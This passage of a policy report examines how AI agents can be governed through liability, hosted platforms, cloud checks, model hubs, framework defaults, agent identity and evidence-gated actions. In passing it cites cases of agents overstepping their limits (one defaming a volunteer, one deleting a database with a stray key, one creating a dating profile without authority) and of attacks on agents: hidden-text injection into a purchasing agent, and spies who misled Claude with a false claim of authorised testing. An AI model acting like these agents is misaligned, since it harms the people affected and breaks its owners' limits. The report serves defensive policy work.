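All of these routes depend on finding a defendant that can pay. A start-up may soon shut down or run out of money, and lawyers call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof". Suppose the hidden text had reached every business using the purchasing agent and exposed 5,000 people, who lost €300 each, or €1.5 million in total. If the start-up had €60,000 left, each person would get €12, before legal costs.

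Some of those victims could still turn to the businesses that held their data. People who are injured or whose property is damaged may be able to claim from the model developer, because any liable company can be made to pay in full. The directive allows but doesn't require EU countries to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when every liable company is insolvent.

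Anonymous builders are harder to sue. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, would have had to identify the agent's owner before he could sue for defamation. A court can sometimes order a website or a model provider to reveal who holds an account, but an agent running on downloaded weights has no account with a model provider.

The shops that the Cairn operator attacked have even less legal recourse, because the attacker is unidentified and probably abroad. Product liability doesn't help either, because the agents weren't defective and did what their operator wanted. A shop might recover some of its loss from its own insurer, or from a supplier that failed to fix a known security flaw. The threat of damages won't have deterred the operator, who had little reason to expect a lawsuit.

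## Do developers' agent kits and hosted platforms bring agent-building back under their control?

Finding out who is responsible for an agent is easier when a known company runs it and keeps the logs. Model developers now offer to do this for outside builders on hosted agent platforms. They also give away agent SDKs, whose code runs on the builder's own machines. OpenAI released its Agents SDK in March 2025, and Anthropic released the Claude Agent SDK that September. A hosted platform gives the model developer much more control than an ordinary API does, but an SDK adds little.

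### Who runs the loop

If the start-up that sells refund agents uses OpenAI's SDK, the loop and the cap on refunds both stay on the start-up's server, and OpenAI receives much the same requests as it would from a loop written by hand. *OpenAI Agents SDK*, a copy of the kit's documentation, describes the model provider as a setting that defaults to OpenAI. OpenLink Software, a software vendor, says more than 100 models from other companies work with the SDK. If OpenAI closed the start-up's account, the start-up could keep its code and connect it to one of those models.

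On a hosted platform, the builder describes the agent and the provider runs it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced such a service in September 2026, as a public beta. Its example is an agent that finds out why a web service keeps failing. In plain words, the builder's request contains:

```
model:        GPT-6 Astra
tools:        the company's monitoring system
helpers:      up to 3 further agents working in parallel
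environment:  a sandbox on OpenAI's servers
task:         investigate the errors of the last 30 minutes
              and save findings and recommendations
```

OpenAI's servers run the agent's loop, so the builder doesn't write one. They call the model, send its tool calls to the sandbox, collect the results and shorten the history when it gets too long. They also coordinate the helpers and, according to OpenAI's *Agents API*, handle recovery.

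The builder can run the sandbox at OpenAI, at a partner such as Cloudflare, or on their own machines. The last option lets a company keep its files in-house, but the agent's loop still runs at OpenAI and needs the result of each tool call, so whatever the agent reads for its task reaches OpenAI.

A provider already sees most of an agent's transcript through an ordinary API, so hosting the agent's loop adds less visibility than one might expect. Hosting the loop does let the provider know for certain which requests belong to the same task and stop a run between steps. If it also hosts the sandbox, it can see what a command did without relying on the builder's program to report it. But the start-up's refund tool could still run on the start-up's server, and the provider still wouldn't know whether a shopper's complaint was genuine.

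| | OpenAI's Agents SDK | OpenAI's Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI can see | Requests to its models, plus a record of each run unless the builder turns that off | All the steps of the loop, plus the sandbox if OpenAI hosts it |
| What OpenAI sets by default | Its own models and the recording of runs | The loop, including how it handles long tasks |
| What OpenAI can forbid | Uses of its models that break its policies | The same, plus anything it decides the loop or its sandbox won't do |
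| What OpenAI can switch off | Access to its models | The model, the loop and its own sandbox |

### Which safeguards are on by default

The Agents SDK records each run by default. According to *Tracing*, a copy of the SDK's documentation, the record includes the model's output, tool calls, guardrail checks and the points where one agent hands a task to another. The builder can view it on a dashboard. This gives OpenAI some information that an ordinary API wouldn't, such as whether a guardrail was triggered. But the recording is meant for debugging and monitoring, and a builder can disable it with one line of code. It isn't available to organisations whose contracts rule out data retention.

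Guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of an agent, are the builder's job. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* treats them as part of the instructions that the builder writes. Another OpenAI guide uses an assistant for a private equity firm to show how a company can put its rules in one package that all its agents install. This is a good way to keep its agents consistent, but only if the company writes the rules and its staff install the package.

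A guardrail can also fail without stopping the agent. OpenAI publishes a library of ready-made checks, and if one of them can't run, the default is to report no problem and continue. If the start-up added a check for customers who try to trick its refund agent, but mistyped the name of the model that does the checking, every message would pass. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", and builders can switch on a stricter mode that raises an error instead. The default makes sense for an agent that tracks parcels, since customers would rather get an answer than an error, but it is a poor choice for an agent that pays out money.

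*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared agent-building products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and found that guardrails depended on the builder in all three. In OpenAI's AgentKit, for example, builders drew the agent as a diagram and had to add each approval step by hand. The paper proposes a rival design in which a separate program enforces the rules, so Xu and colleagues had reason to stress this weakness. The products have also changed since October 2025. But the AI Agent Index independently found that business platforms mostly leave guardrails to their customers.

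Sandboxes have become easier to get. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK with new sandbox support for safer AI agents* reports that OpenAI added support for them to its SDK in 2026, and that builders can use an outside provider's sandbox or their own. A sandbox would help a great deal with an agent that deletes the wrong files. It would have helped much less with the caterer's purchasing agent, because that agent was allowed to read both the bookings file and unknown web pages. Neither an SDK nor a hosted loop separates those permissions for the builder.

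### A builder's tools can disappear

OpenAI launched Agent Builder, the diagram tool in AgentKit, in October 2025. On 3 June 2026 it told customers that the tool would close on 30 November. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) now carries a note recommending the Agents SDK for builders who want to keep their agent as code, and Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for those who prefer to describe it in ordinary language.

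The closure therefore pushed some builders out of OpenAI's hosting and others further into its products. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer tells another that their chat window will remain but they will have to run the agent behind it themselves. The developer also warns that builders can export their agents only while the old dashboard is up. Anyone who moved an agent had good reason to check that its approval steps still worked afterwards.

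OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the same closing date for Agent Builder, for its service for testing agents, and for the prompts that builders had stored with OpenAI. An older interface for building assistants was due to close in August, after a year's notice. Microsoft scheduled its own version of that interface to close on the same day and directed customers to its hosted agent service, according to a notice quoted on a Microsoft (2026) support page.

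The same power is useful for safety, because OpenAI could withdraw a model that turned out to have a dangerous flaw from every agent that uses its servers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it. Builders who depend on the platform also have to accept withdrawals that have nothing to do with safety.

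Developers can also favour their own agents through prices. A company that sells a flat monthly subscription can limit it to its own products and charge by the token for use in outside frameworks. This matters a lot for a program like OpenClaw, which runs all day. An owner whose subscription stopped working with OpenClaw would have to pay by the token, switch to a local model or use the developer's own agent.

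### The Cursor case

The clearest dispute over this kind of power concerned Cursor, a popular coding tool whose agents ran on several companies' models. In 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX had already absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, and wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor, an OpenAI customer, now belonged to one of OpenAI's rivals.

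SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it made the decision because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also said it had a new level of accountability for how people used its upcoming model, Astra.

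That is partly a safety argument, and a reasonable one. A developer should be able to withhold a model with dangerous hacking skills from a customer it believes breaks its rules. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. The market research firm IDC concluded in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

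The details of the cutoff fit both readings. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying standard prices. This would have given OpenAI a direct account with each developer, which helps with monitoring, as well as the customer relationship. The models' output would still have appeared in a program SpaceX owned, so the arrangement seems a weak safeguard against SpaceX misusing that output. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, added that several of Cursor's most convenient features depended on access through Cursor itself and wouldn't have worked with a personal key.

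OpenAI didn't go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections for its models and their outputs. The mention of outputs suggests that one of its main worries was a rival distilling its models.

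Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). It is also unclear what the new protections are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. Neither guess has been confirmed.

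So an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI found a contract that met its concerns or decided the business was worth the risk. But the episode does show how much the outcome depends on a builder's bargaining power. Cursor's new owner was one of the most valuable companies in the United States, and it still waited 96 days to learn whether Cursor would keep some of its most important models. A start-up with ten employees would probably have had to accept the first letter.

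### What draws builders in

Hosted platforms attract builders mainly by taking over dull and difficult work. An agent that runs for days needs somewhere to store files, a way to recover from failures and a way to fit a long history into the model's memory. OpenAI charges nothing extra for running the loop, so builders pay for the model's tokens and tools, as they would anyway. One customer told OpenAI that its agent's score on an internal test rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after the switch. OpenAI chose that testimonial and didn't describe the test, so the result shows only that some builders are pleased.

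Builders may also get better results when the model and the scaffold come from the same company. OpenAI says it improves its loop alongside its models, and SpaceX went further by training a model, Grok 4.5, together with Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 beat comparable models on engineering work, according to the company. That comparison doesn't show how much the joint training helped, which would require testing the same model in Cursor and in an outside framework. But a model plausibly works best with the tools it was trained with, and if so, builders who choose a neutral framework would give up some performance.

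The same effect could matter for safety, since OpenAI found that a model could attack the systems around it far less often when it ran in ChatGPT's scaffold. If a hosted platform passed on that benefit, inexperienced builders would get it without knowing it existed. It is uncertain whether the Agents API does, because it runs Codex's loop and builders supply their own instructions.

It is hard to say how many builders have moved. OpenAI says that millions of people use Codex and ChatGPT for Work, but those are finished products, and its announcement of the Agents API gives no number of builders. Datadog reports that use of frameworks nearly doubled in a year, which suggests that many companies still assemble agents inside their own services, but its figures don't measure how many others went straight to a hosted platform.

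### What draws them away

Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* describes a trade-off among three kinds of product. Frameworks that work with any model often don't get the most out of the best ones. SDKs from model developers stay closer to the model but often make it harder to see what the scaffold is doing. Hosted services are the easiest to use, but they restrict where agents run and how they reach sensitive data. A bank with strict rules about its records may rule out hosted services whatever they cost.

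Developers have made it easier to leave their kits and platforms, partly to attract builders who worry about lock-in. OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex loop, so a builder can copy it and run it elsewhere. Xu and colleagues describe Google's kit as open-source and able to work with any model, although Google also sells a hosted service for running the agents. They judged that OpenAI's AgentKit carried the greatest risk of lock-in and that Microsoft's more open framework was harder to use. Attackers in the Cairn shop campaign probably separated a developer's scaffold from its model by running Claude Code on DeepSeek.

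Developers who want to customize the model have another reason to leave. OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers train its models further on their own data, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. A start-up that wants a model tuned to its own refund cases will have to use another company's service or an open-weight model.

The newsletter Popular AI advises programmers to keep their instructions, tests and records of past work in a form that doesn't depend on one company. It covers AI that people run at home, so it is likely to favour independence. But the advice suits anyone affected by the Cursor dispute, and it takes little effort to follow from the start. Many organisations already use several models, so they have practical reasons to avoid a platform tied to one developer.

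Builders seem more likely to hand over the agent loop than to commit to one company's models. Few customers care who wrote the code that calls a tool, while the best or cheapest model changes every few months.

### Safety and private power

Central platforms could improve safety because one company can fix a problem for thousands of agents at once, and can change the loop as well as the model. If researchers found a new way to hide instructions in web pages, a platform could add a defence to its loop the same day. A platform's logs would also help people harmed by an agent, because the builder couldn't delete them.

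The size of the benefit depends on who moves. Suppose 100,000 builders are outside any developer's safeguards. Of these, 90,000 have a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster, and 10,000 are ten times as dangerous. Now suppose that half of all the builders move to a platform that prevents 99% of the disasters they would have caused, but that everyone who moves is from the safer group:

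```
before: 90,000 × 0.000001 + 10,000 × 0.00001         = 0.19 expected disasters
after:  40,000 × 0.000001 + 10,000 × 0.00001
        + 50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01                   ≈ 0.14 expected disasters
```

In a made-up example, a hosted platform might cover half of the builders but remove only about a quarter of the risk. The real numbers will differ, but the pattern is likely to hold, because people who intend harm have the most reason to avoid a provider that can watch each step.

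A flaw in a central platform's loop or sandbox could also affect every agent that runs there, along with the passwords those agents use. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in gives some reason for concern, because a company that struggled to supervise its own agents may also struggle to supervise its customers' agents. Most of those agents, though, will be much less capable and have fewer safeguards switched off.

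The competition argument is that a developer able to cut off a dangerous builder can also cut off a rival. The Cursor case shows how hard it is to tell which has happened when contracts are private. The developer can also change prices, close products or give its own agents better access to its models. Builders might then pay more, and users would have fewer agents to choose from.

Both arguments can hold, because they mostly concern different powers. Stopping a run that is attacking someone's server requires visibility and speed, and almost nobody loses if the developer is strict about it. A developer rarely has to end a business customer's contract overnight. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, which suggests that it didn't see an emergency. In cases like that, a developer could reasonably be required to explain its reasons to someone independent before it acts, without weakening its ability to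 stop an attack in progress.

### Which of the four builders would move

The insurer has already moved, because its employee can't program and the company would rather pay a known supplier than maintain a loop. It benefits from the provider's updates and logs, though the employee still decides the agent's permissions. A closure like Agent Builder's would harm the insurer most of the four, since nobody in the claims department could rebuild the agent as code.

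The start-up will probably move only part of its agent to a developer's platform. It can let the developer run the loop while keeping its refund tool, cap and customer records on its own servers. Its main worry is that the developer might one day sell its own refund agent, so it has good reason to keep a version that works with another model. Many businesses that sell agents are in a similar position, and a developer that wanted them on its platform would have to convince them that it won't use their dependence against them.

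The hobbyist runs a downloaded model partly to keep private email away from companies, and a hosted platform would defeat that purpose. Other OpenClaw owners care less about privacy and chose the program because it was free and could do more than a chatbot. They might switch to a developer's own personal agent if it were as capable and took five minutes to set up. Their switching would probably prevent more accidents than any warning on an installer.

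Criminals have the least reason to move to a hosted platform, because it would hold their instructions, their list of victims and a record of each attempt, under an account that the provider could close or hand to the police. The person behind the Cairn shop campaign could run a free framework and pay about $4 per attempt, and no discount on hosting would make up for the loss of secrecy. Some criminals will still use a hosted platform, with a stolen account or a false claim to be doing authorised security testing, as the spies who misled Claude did in 2025. The provider would then have a better chance of catching them than it would through an ordinary API.

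## Where else can safety policy act?

A criminal who avoids every model developer's platform still needs a computer, a model, some agent software and a target. Other companies and volunteers own or supply nearly all of these, and they can refuse the criminal, slow the criminal down or keep a record. The state laws on frontier models put no duties on these companies and volunteers, so most of what they do about agents today is voluntary.

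### Cloud companies and chipmakers

A cloud company can ask for proof of identity before it rents out a server, as a bank does before it opens an account. It already has the name on the payment card, but the card may be stolen. Identity documents or company records would give the police a better lead after an attack.

Such checks hinder agents that act alone, as the RepliBench tests showed, but a person can pass them for the agent, and a criminal can buy someone else's identity documents. These workarounds cost money and may leave a trail, but that doesn't stop a determined attacker.

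It is hard to decide which customers to check. The tighter US rules on renting advanced chips mostly affect companies that train models, and running an agent takes far less computing. The Cairn shop campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens in three weeks. Checking only customers who spend at least $50,000 a month would miss one of that size, while lowering the threshold to $100 would cover very many students, researchers and small firms.

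A cloud company that was the only one to introduce strict checks would lose customers to its competitors, so governments would have to require the checks, preferably in several countries at once. Even then, the checks would miss hobbyists who run agents at home and attackers who hijack other people's models.

Chipmakers have less influence over a single builder. They sell a graphics card once, often through a shop, and the same card runs video games. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. The open-source product combines monitoring, restricted workspaces and limits on what an agent can access. The start-up could use it to contain its refund agent, but the criminal won't install it.

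### Model hubs

Most people who download a model get it from a hub, a website where developers publish weights. Özcan and colleagues describe Hugging Face as the central hub. In July 2025 it hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. A large share of the distribution of new models therefore goes through one company.

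A hub can refuse to host a model, remove it, or ask downloaders who they are and what they want it for. Hugging Face already lets publishers choose whether to require downloaders' contact details. If a hub made that decision itself, it could put the tiered release of weights into practice. It could also remove copies that somebody has retrained not to refuse requests, like the models that BOSSAI's operator ran.

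Removal would mainly hinder newcomers, since copies that people have already downloaded would keep circulating. It would also affect honest users, such as researchers who study how refusals work and security teams who need a model that won't refuse, as Hugging Face's team did in July. A hub would have to judge these cases one at a time, which is hard with hundreds of thousands of models.

Checking uploads for leaked passwords is easier to justify. OpenAI's agents used passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had left in public. Finding and cancelling such keys causes honest users little trouble and protects them whatever model an attacker uses.

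Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the hub's policy harder to predict. According to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and promised to leave the site open. Nvidia will then supply the chips, the download site and a set of safety tools, so it could offer downloaded models with a restricted workspace on by default. But it earns more when more people run models on their own chips, so it has little reason to restrict popular models. As an American company, Nvidia might also receive an order like the one that suspended Fable 5, and users who expected that could move to a hub in another country.

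### Frameworks and registries

Agent framework developers can help hobbyists more than cloud companies can, because they choose the default settings. OpenClaw's maintainers removed the option to run the gateway without authentication, but they still leave the sandbox off by default.

Agent frameworks could also have better defaults for passwords and keys. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, describes how people commonly give agents their own logins or long-lived API keys. These keys often sit unprotected in settings files, and anyone who finds one can use it without proving who they are. A framework could instead request a separate key for each task, which would expire soon afterwards and give access only to what the task needs. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a key from an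 unrelated file, and the command would have failed if that key had already expired.

More approval steps may not help. NIST compares them to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until the person gives in and accepts one. People whose agents ask permission every minute learn to click "allow" without reading. One alternative NIST suggests is a "flight plan," in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. A hobbyist might allow the agent to read mail and draft replies for a week, and the program would interrupt only if the agent tried something else, such as sending a reply.

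Registries can screen the skills, or add-ons, that agents install, but even ClawHub's best scanner missed a large share of those that needed a human check. Screening would work better if the framework also limited what each skill could access, so that a weather skill the scanner missed couldn't read the owner's email.

Maintainers would have to make these changes, and many are volunteers. Governments and companies that depend on a framework could pay for security staff without restricting anyone. NIST argues that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", and OpenClaw's exposed control panels support this. Defaults do little to stop criminals, who can delete them.

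### The services where agents act

An attacker can choose the model, the framework and the server, but still has to deal with the security of the site they target. A shop can limit login attempts, an email provider can limit how many messages a new account sends, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment. These measures work the same way whether the agent runs on Claude or on a modified model on someone's own computer.

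In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A hobbyist whose agent makes such a purchase may therefore have some recourse, but those rules wouldn't help the caterer's wedding client, whose address was leaked.

Services also need their own records, because after a break-in the agent's owner has the transcript and may be unwilling to share it or impossible to find. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that official US guidance on rogue agents leaves their victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in victims buying more protection, but the Hugging Face intrusion supports his point, since Hugging Face's staff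 had to work from the traces on their own systems.

Ordinary logs can also mislead. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that when an agent uses an employee's login, the log shows that the account opened a file, but not whether the employee or the agent did it. The insurer might not be able to tell from its logs which of them opened a file.

The main cost of checks on services falls on people. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day, 1,000 of them hostile agents, and introduces a test that stops 90% of the agents but also wrongly stops 2% of everyone else:

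```
hostile agents stopped = 1,000 × 0.90    =   900
other visitors stopped = 99,000 × 0.02   = 1,980

share of stopped visitors who did nothing wrong
                       = 1,980 / 2,880   ≈ 69%
```

These figures are invented, but any test will produce many false alarms when attackers are a small share of visitors. Some people, including those who use screen readers or old phones, will find the test harder than others do. A service can reduce the harm by letting anyone look around and checking visitors only at steps such as changing a delivery address or sending money. It would also help to know which visitors are agents.

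### Agents that say who they are

Websites usually recognise a program from its internet address and its user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Anyone can change that line, so an agent can easily pass for a person using Chrome. A signed request is much harder to fake. The company behind the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, and the website checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if the signature was made without the secret key or if the signed parts have been changed.

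Few agents offered this by the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues recorded the practices of their 30 products.

| Practice on the web | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publish a stable user-agent string and address ranges | 7 |
| Use a string like Chrome's and home or local addresses | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| State that their crawlers obey robots.txt | 6 |
| Publish no clear statement about how they behave on websites | 16 |

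Robots.txt is a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may read. It dates from a time when those visitors were mostly search engines. Perplexity argues that its assistant doesn't have to obey the file when it fetches a page for a user, because it works "just like a human assistant". Browser Use, another of the 30, advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots.

Perplexity has a reasonable point, since a blind person whose agent reads a page aloud shouldn't need the site's permission. The argument is weaker for an agent that opens accounts or buys up concert tickets, because the site has to deal with the results. Identification could also let a shop admit its own shopping assistant and block everyone else's, so competition authorities might need to watch how large platforms use it.

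A signature like ChatGPT Agent's identifies the product, but the website also needs to know whom the agent works for and what that person has allowed. A white paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes a way for people to give agents authority that services can verify and audit. The agent would identify itself as separate from its owner and show the limits of its permission. If the dating site MoltMatch had required this, it could have seen that Jack Luo's agent had no authority to create a profile for him.

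Each agent could also have an identifier and an entry in a registry that names the person or company responsible for it. Reid and colleagues note that penalties such as dismissal don't work on agents, whose identities are short-lived, so the entry has to lead to someone who can answer for them. This is fairly easy inside a company, because the employer controls the accounts. NIST lists existing protocols that can handle much of it, including OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access without sharing their password. It is much harder outside companies, because a business has almost no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. NIST describes work on linking consumers' agents to their owners as still at an early stage. Local agents are also difficult to include in any central list.

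Malicious builders won't sign their requests or register. Signing and registration are still useful, because a site can give agents it recognises higher limits and treat all other traffic with its usual caution. But that other traffic includes every human visitor, so if sites tighten their rules for anyone without a signature, people may have to prove that they are human to read a page.

That proof could seriously threaten privacy. Frances Zelazny of the company Prove suggests tying a biometric, such as a face or fingerprint, to a person's account. This would make stolen logins less useful, but people can't replace a face after a leak. A company or government with access to the records could also follow someone across many sites. A registry could work more like car number plates, where everyone can see the number but only certain authorities can look up the owner. This would have helped Scott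 Shambaugh find out whose agent had attacked him, but it would also expose dissidents in countries where the authorities threaten them. Requiring identification seems easier to justify for agents that spend money or open accounts than for ones that only read public pages.

### Proof before a consequential step

An agent can take an unjustified action even when we know who sent it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting agents plan freely but removing their power to carry out certain high-risk actions. Hospitals treat doctors similarly. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for dangerous drug combinations and a valid licence.

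In the proposal, the agent tells a central program, the hub, which action it wants to take. The hub replies with a random identifier for that request and a list of the evidence it requires. The agent collects the evidence from independent sources, each of which signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub then applies a fixed rule:

```
action a, request identifier n, required sources S

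permit a only if
    for every source s in S:
        the signature of s is valid
        the identifier in the answer of s is n
        the answer of s has not expired
    and rule_a(all the signed facts) = yes

otherwise refuse
```

The signature stops the agent from inventing evidence, and the identifier stops it from reusing evidence from an earlier request. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent asks to deploy new software. The evidence comes from the testing system, the code-review system and a security scanner. The rule requires that all tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two people approved the change and that the scanner found no serious flaws. If the evidence meets the rule, the hub installs the software or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so, and records the decision in a log that shows any tampering.

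The same idea would suit the start-up's refund agent. At present the model has only the shopper's word that a lamp never arrived. The hub could require a signed statement from the courier that the parcel is missing and one from the payment company that nobody has already refunded the order. Even if a shopper tricked the model, the refund wouldn't go through without both statements.

The system works only if the agent has no other way to act. A stray key like the one in the PocketOS case would let it bypass the hub. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that a source can sign something false, that a fact can change before the evidence expires, and that someone has to decide which actions count as high-risk. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through steps that each pass the rule. The proposal has a working demonstration but no record of use in a real organisation. Collecting evidence for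 every small action would also be slow and expensive.

Simpler checks can cover the small actions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts each tool call, checks it against written rules outside the model, and refuses anything the rules don't permit. If the check itself breaks down, the prototype also refuses the call, whereas OpenAI's ready-made guardrails let the agent continue by default. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds in early measurements, so at that speed a job with 1,000 tool calls would take less than ten seconds longer.

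The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, it can let an agent install software on a company computer but require someone to inform the head of security afterwards, and raise an alarm if this doesn't happen in time. The prototype still only simulates checking agents' credentials. Joshi and colleagues cite a joint advisory in which CISA, the US National Security Agency and allied agencies recommend the same general approach of checking the rules at every call instead of once at the start.

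The owners of the systems where agents act have to introduce these checks. Banks and hospitals have good reason to start, because they already demand evidence from people. A bank that required independent confirmation for large transfers would protect its customers from criminals' agents as well as from their own agents.

### What NIST and Singapore have produced

NIST began its work on agents early in 2026. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consisted mostly of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and how agents differ from other software. Later that month, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a wider programme, led by CAISI, to support industry-developed standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security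 and identity.

The concept paper drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to NIST's Ryan Galluzzo. Some respondents wanted new standards for agents, but more favoured adapting existing ones. NIST decided to cover consumers' agents as well as companies', which matters for the hobbyist.

NIST's latest result is a set of ten design principles from 27 October 2026, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should take part when the stakes are high. A separate system should decide what the agent may do, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

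NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet these principles. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide that shows how to build such systems with products companies can already buy. None of this is compulsory, and some regulators are waiting to address agents. Joshi and colleagues report that US banking regulators left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, while reminding banks that they remain responsible for the agents they use.

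Singapore moved faster, launching a framework in January 2026 for businesses that deploy agents. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The framework advises businesses to limit an agent's risks before using it, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies and advice on systems of several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

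The framework is guidance for organisations, so it would help the insurer most. The insurer's staff could use it to decide which claims a person should review and to avoid approving whatever the agent suggests. It would help a hobbyist less, because a hobbyist has no compliance department to read it.

### Three tiers of governance

The three tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish for multi-agent systems help explain why no single organisation can do all of this. A system's tier depends on the least governance that any two of its agents share.

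| Tier | Who governs | Why the parties can trust each other | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation runs every agent | They know where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | An agreement or a go-between vouches for members | Each organisation, plus whoever runs the shared scheme |
| Open | No central authority | They verify each other, or don't trust each other | Each organisation, plus collective action such as public standards |

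The insurer's claims agent is in the singular tier as long as it works only with the company's other agents. If several insurers' agents settled claims with one another under common rules, they would be in the federated tier, and the scheme could suspend a member that broke them. The start-up enters the open tier once shoppers send their own agents to ask for refunds. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are. The start-up could stay out of the open tier by accepting refund requests only from people who have logged in, though it would struggle to tell whether an agent had used the login.

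The tiers help policymakers see who could act on a problem. In the singular tier, the organisation can mostly handle problems itself. The open tier depends on things that no company has much reason to build alone, such as registries and common ways to check an agent's identity, so public money and official standards would help most there. Reid and colleagues don't recommend particular policies. They also leave out cases where a person breaks the agreed rules, so their framework is a better guide to accidents between honest organisations than to crime.

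### Which builders each measure would reach

Most of these measures work best on people who mean no harm. Criminals find them hardest to avoid at the point of attack, where the victim's own security matters more than anything the attacker has installed. The table assumes that the people in the second column will act.

| Control point | Who has to act | Hobbyist | Start-up | Insurer | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
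| Customer checks by cloud companies | Cloud companies, under a common government rule | No, the agent runs at home | Yes | Through its platform provider | Only if they rent a server without a false identity or stolen account |
| Limits on model hubs | Hub owners and model publishers | Yes, at the download | Only if it uses open weights | Hardly | Delayed, unless they already have a copy |
| Safe defaults and screened registries | Framework maintainers | Yes, more than any other measure | Yes, until it changes them | Its platform provider sets the defaults | No |
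| Checks by websites, banks and mail companies | Each service | Yes | Yes | When the agent acts outside the company | Yes |
| Agent identification | Model developers, builders, services and standards bodies | If it is easy and protects privacy | Yes | Yes | No, though services can trust unidentified visitors less |
| Independent proof before high-risk actions | Owners of the systems where the actions happen | At a bank or shop that requires it | Yes | Yes | At any target that requires it |
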